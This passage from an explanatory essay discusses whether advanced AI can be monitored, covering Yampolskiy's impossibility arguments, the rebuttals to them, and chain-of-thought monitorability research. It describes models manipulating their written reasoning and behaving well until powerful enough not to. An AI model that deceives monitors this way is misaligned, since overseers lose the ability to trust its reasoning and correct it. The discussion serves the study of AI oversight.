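Developers may object to showing confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. An open-weight model running on the developer's own hardware avoids this, although it may be less capable and miss more. The outside overseer, not the developer, should choose the model and confirm which one ran. When the two analysts disagree, people should read the disputed records.

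### Is advanced AI impossible to monitor?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks remedies like these will eventually fail. He argues that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI well enough to foresee certain capabilities. People think too slowly and understand too little of what such systems do, new abilities can emerge without warning, and a system may behave well until it has enough power to stop behaving well. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) claims more broadly that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. He writes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake.

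In the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Yampolskiy explains that he looks for proofs of impossibility like those in computer science. His model is Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied that proof to AI safety in a 2021 paper. A program could run some other program and then do something harmful. It would do harm only if the other program stopped, so a procedure that could judge the safety of every program would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

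*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) argues that nobody needs to judge every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers regularly verify particular programs, and they can design software to make this easier. This argument defeats the claim that Turing's proof rules out safe AI. It is less reassuring about current models, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from code written to be checked. The Centre also accepts that complex systems may be unpredictable in practice.

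Yampolskiy's argument about foreseeing capabilities also concerns a harder task than most of the oversight discussed here. A monitor that checks whether a file left the company yesterday doesn't have to predict what the system will be able to do next year. AI monitors can also read fast enough to answer the objection that humans are too slow, but the overseer then has to decide whether to trust them. Yampolskiy's argument applies most strongly to certifying that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran's similar but narrower result is that no behavioural test can expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one.

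Other researchers treat monitoring as a matter of degree. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading a model's written reasoning as an imperfect but promising safeguard that developers could lose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents ways to measure how well this works, and says that it can be far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. Monitoring can therefore be useful even if it can never be perfect. An overseer who catches 80% of violations is much better off than one who catches none, unless a single miss would be catastrophic, which is the case that worries Yampolskiy.

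Later developments partly support him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Fortune (2026) reports that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this reasoning, and that models can now complete some complex tasks without writing any. Network logs and storage records don't depend on what a model writes about itself, so monitors with access to them will matter more as transcripts become less reliable.
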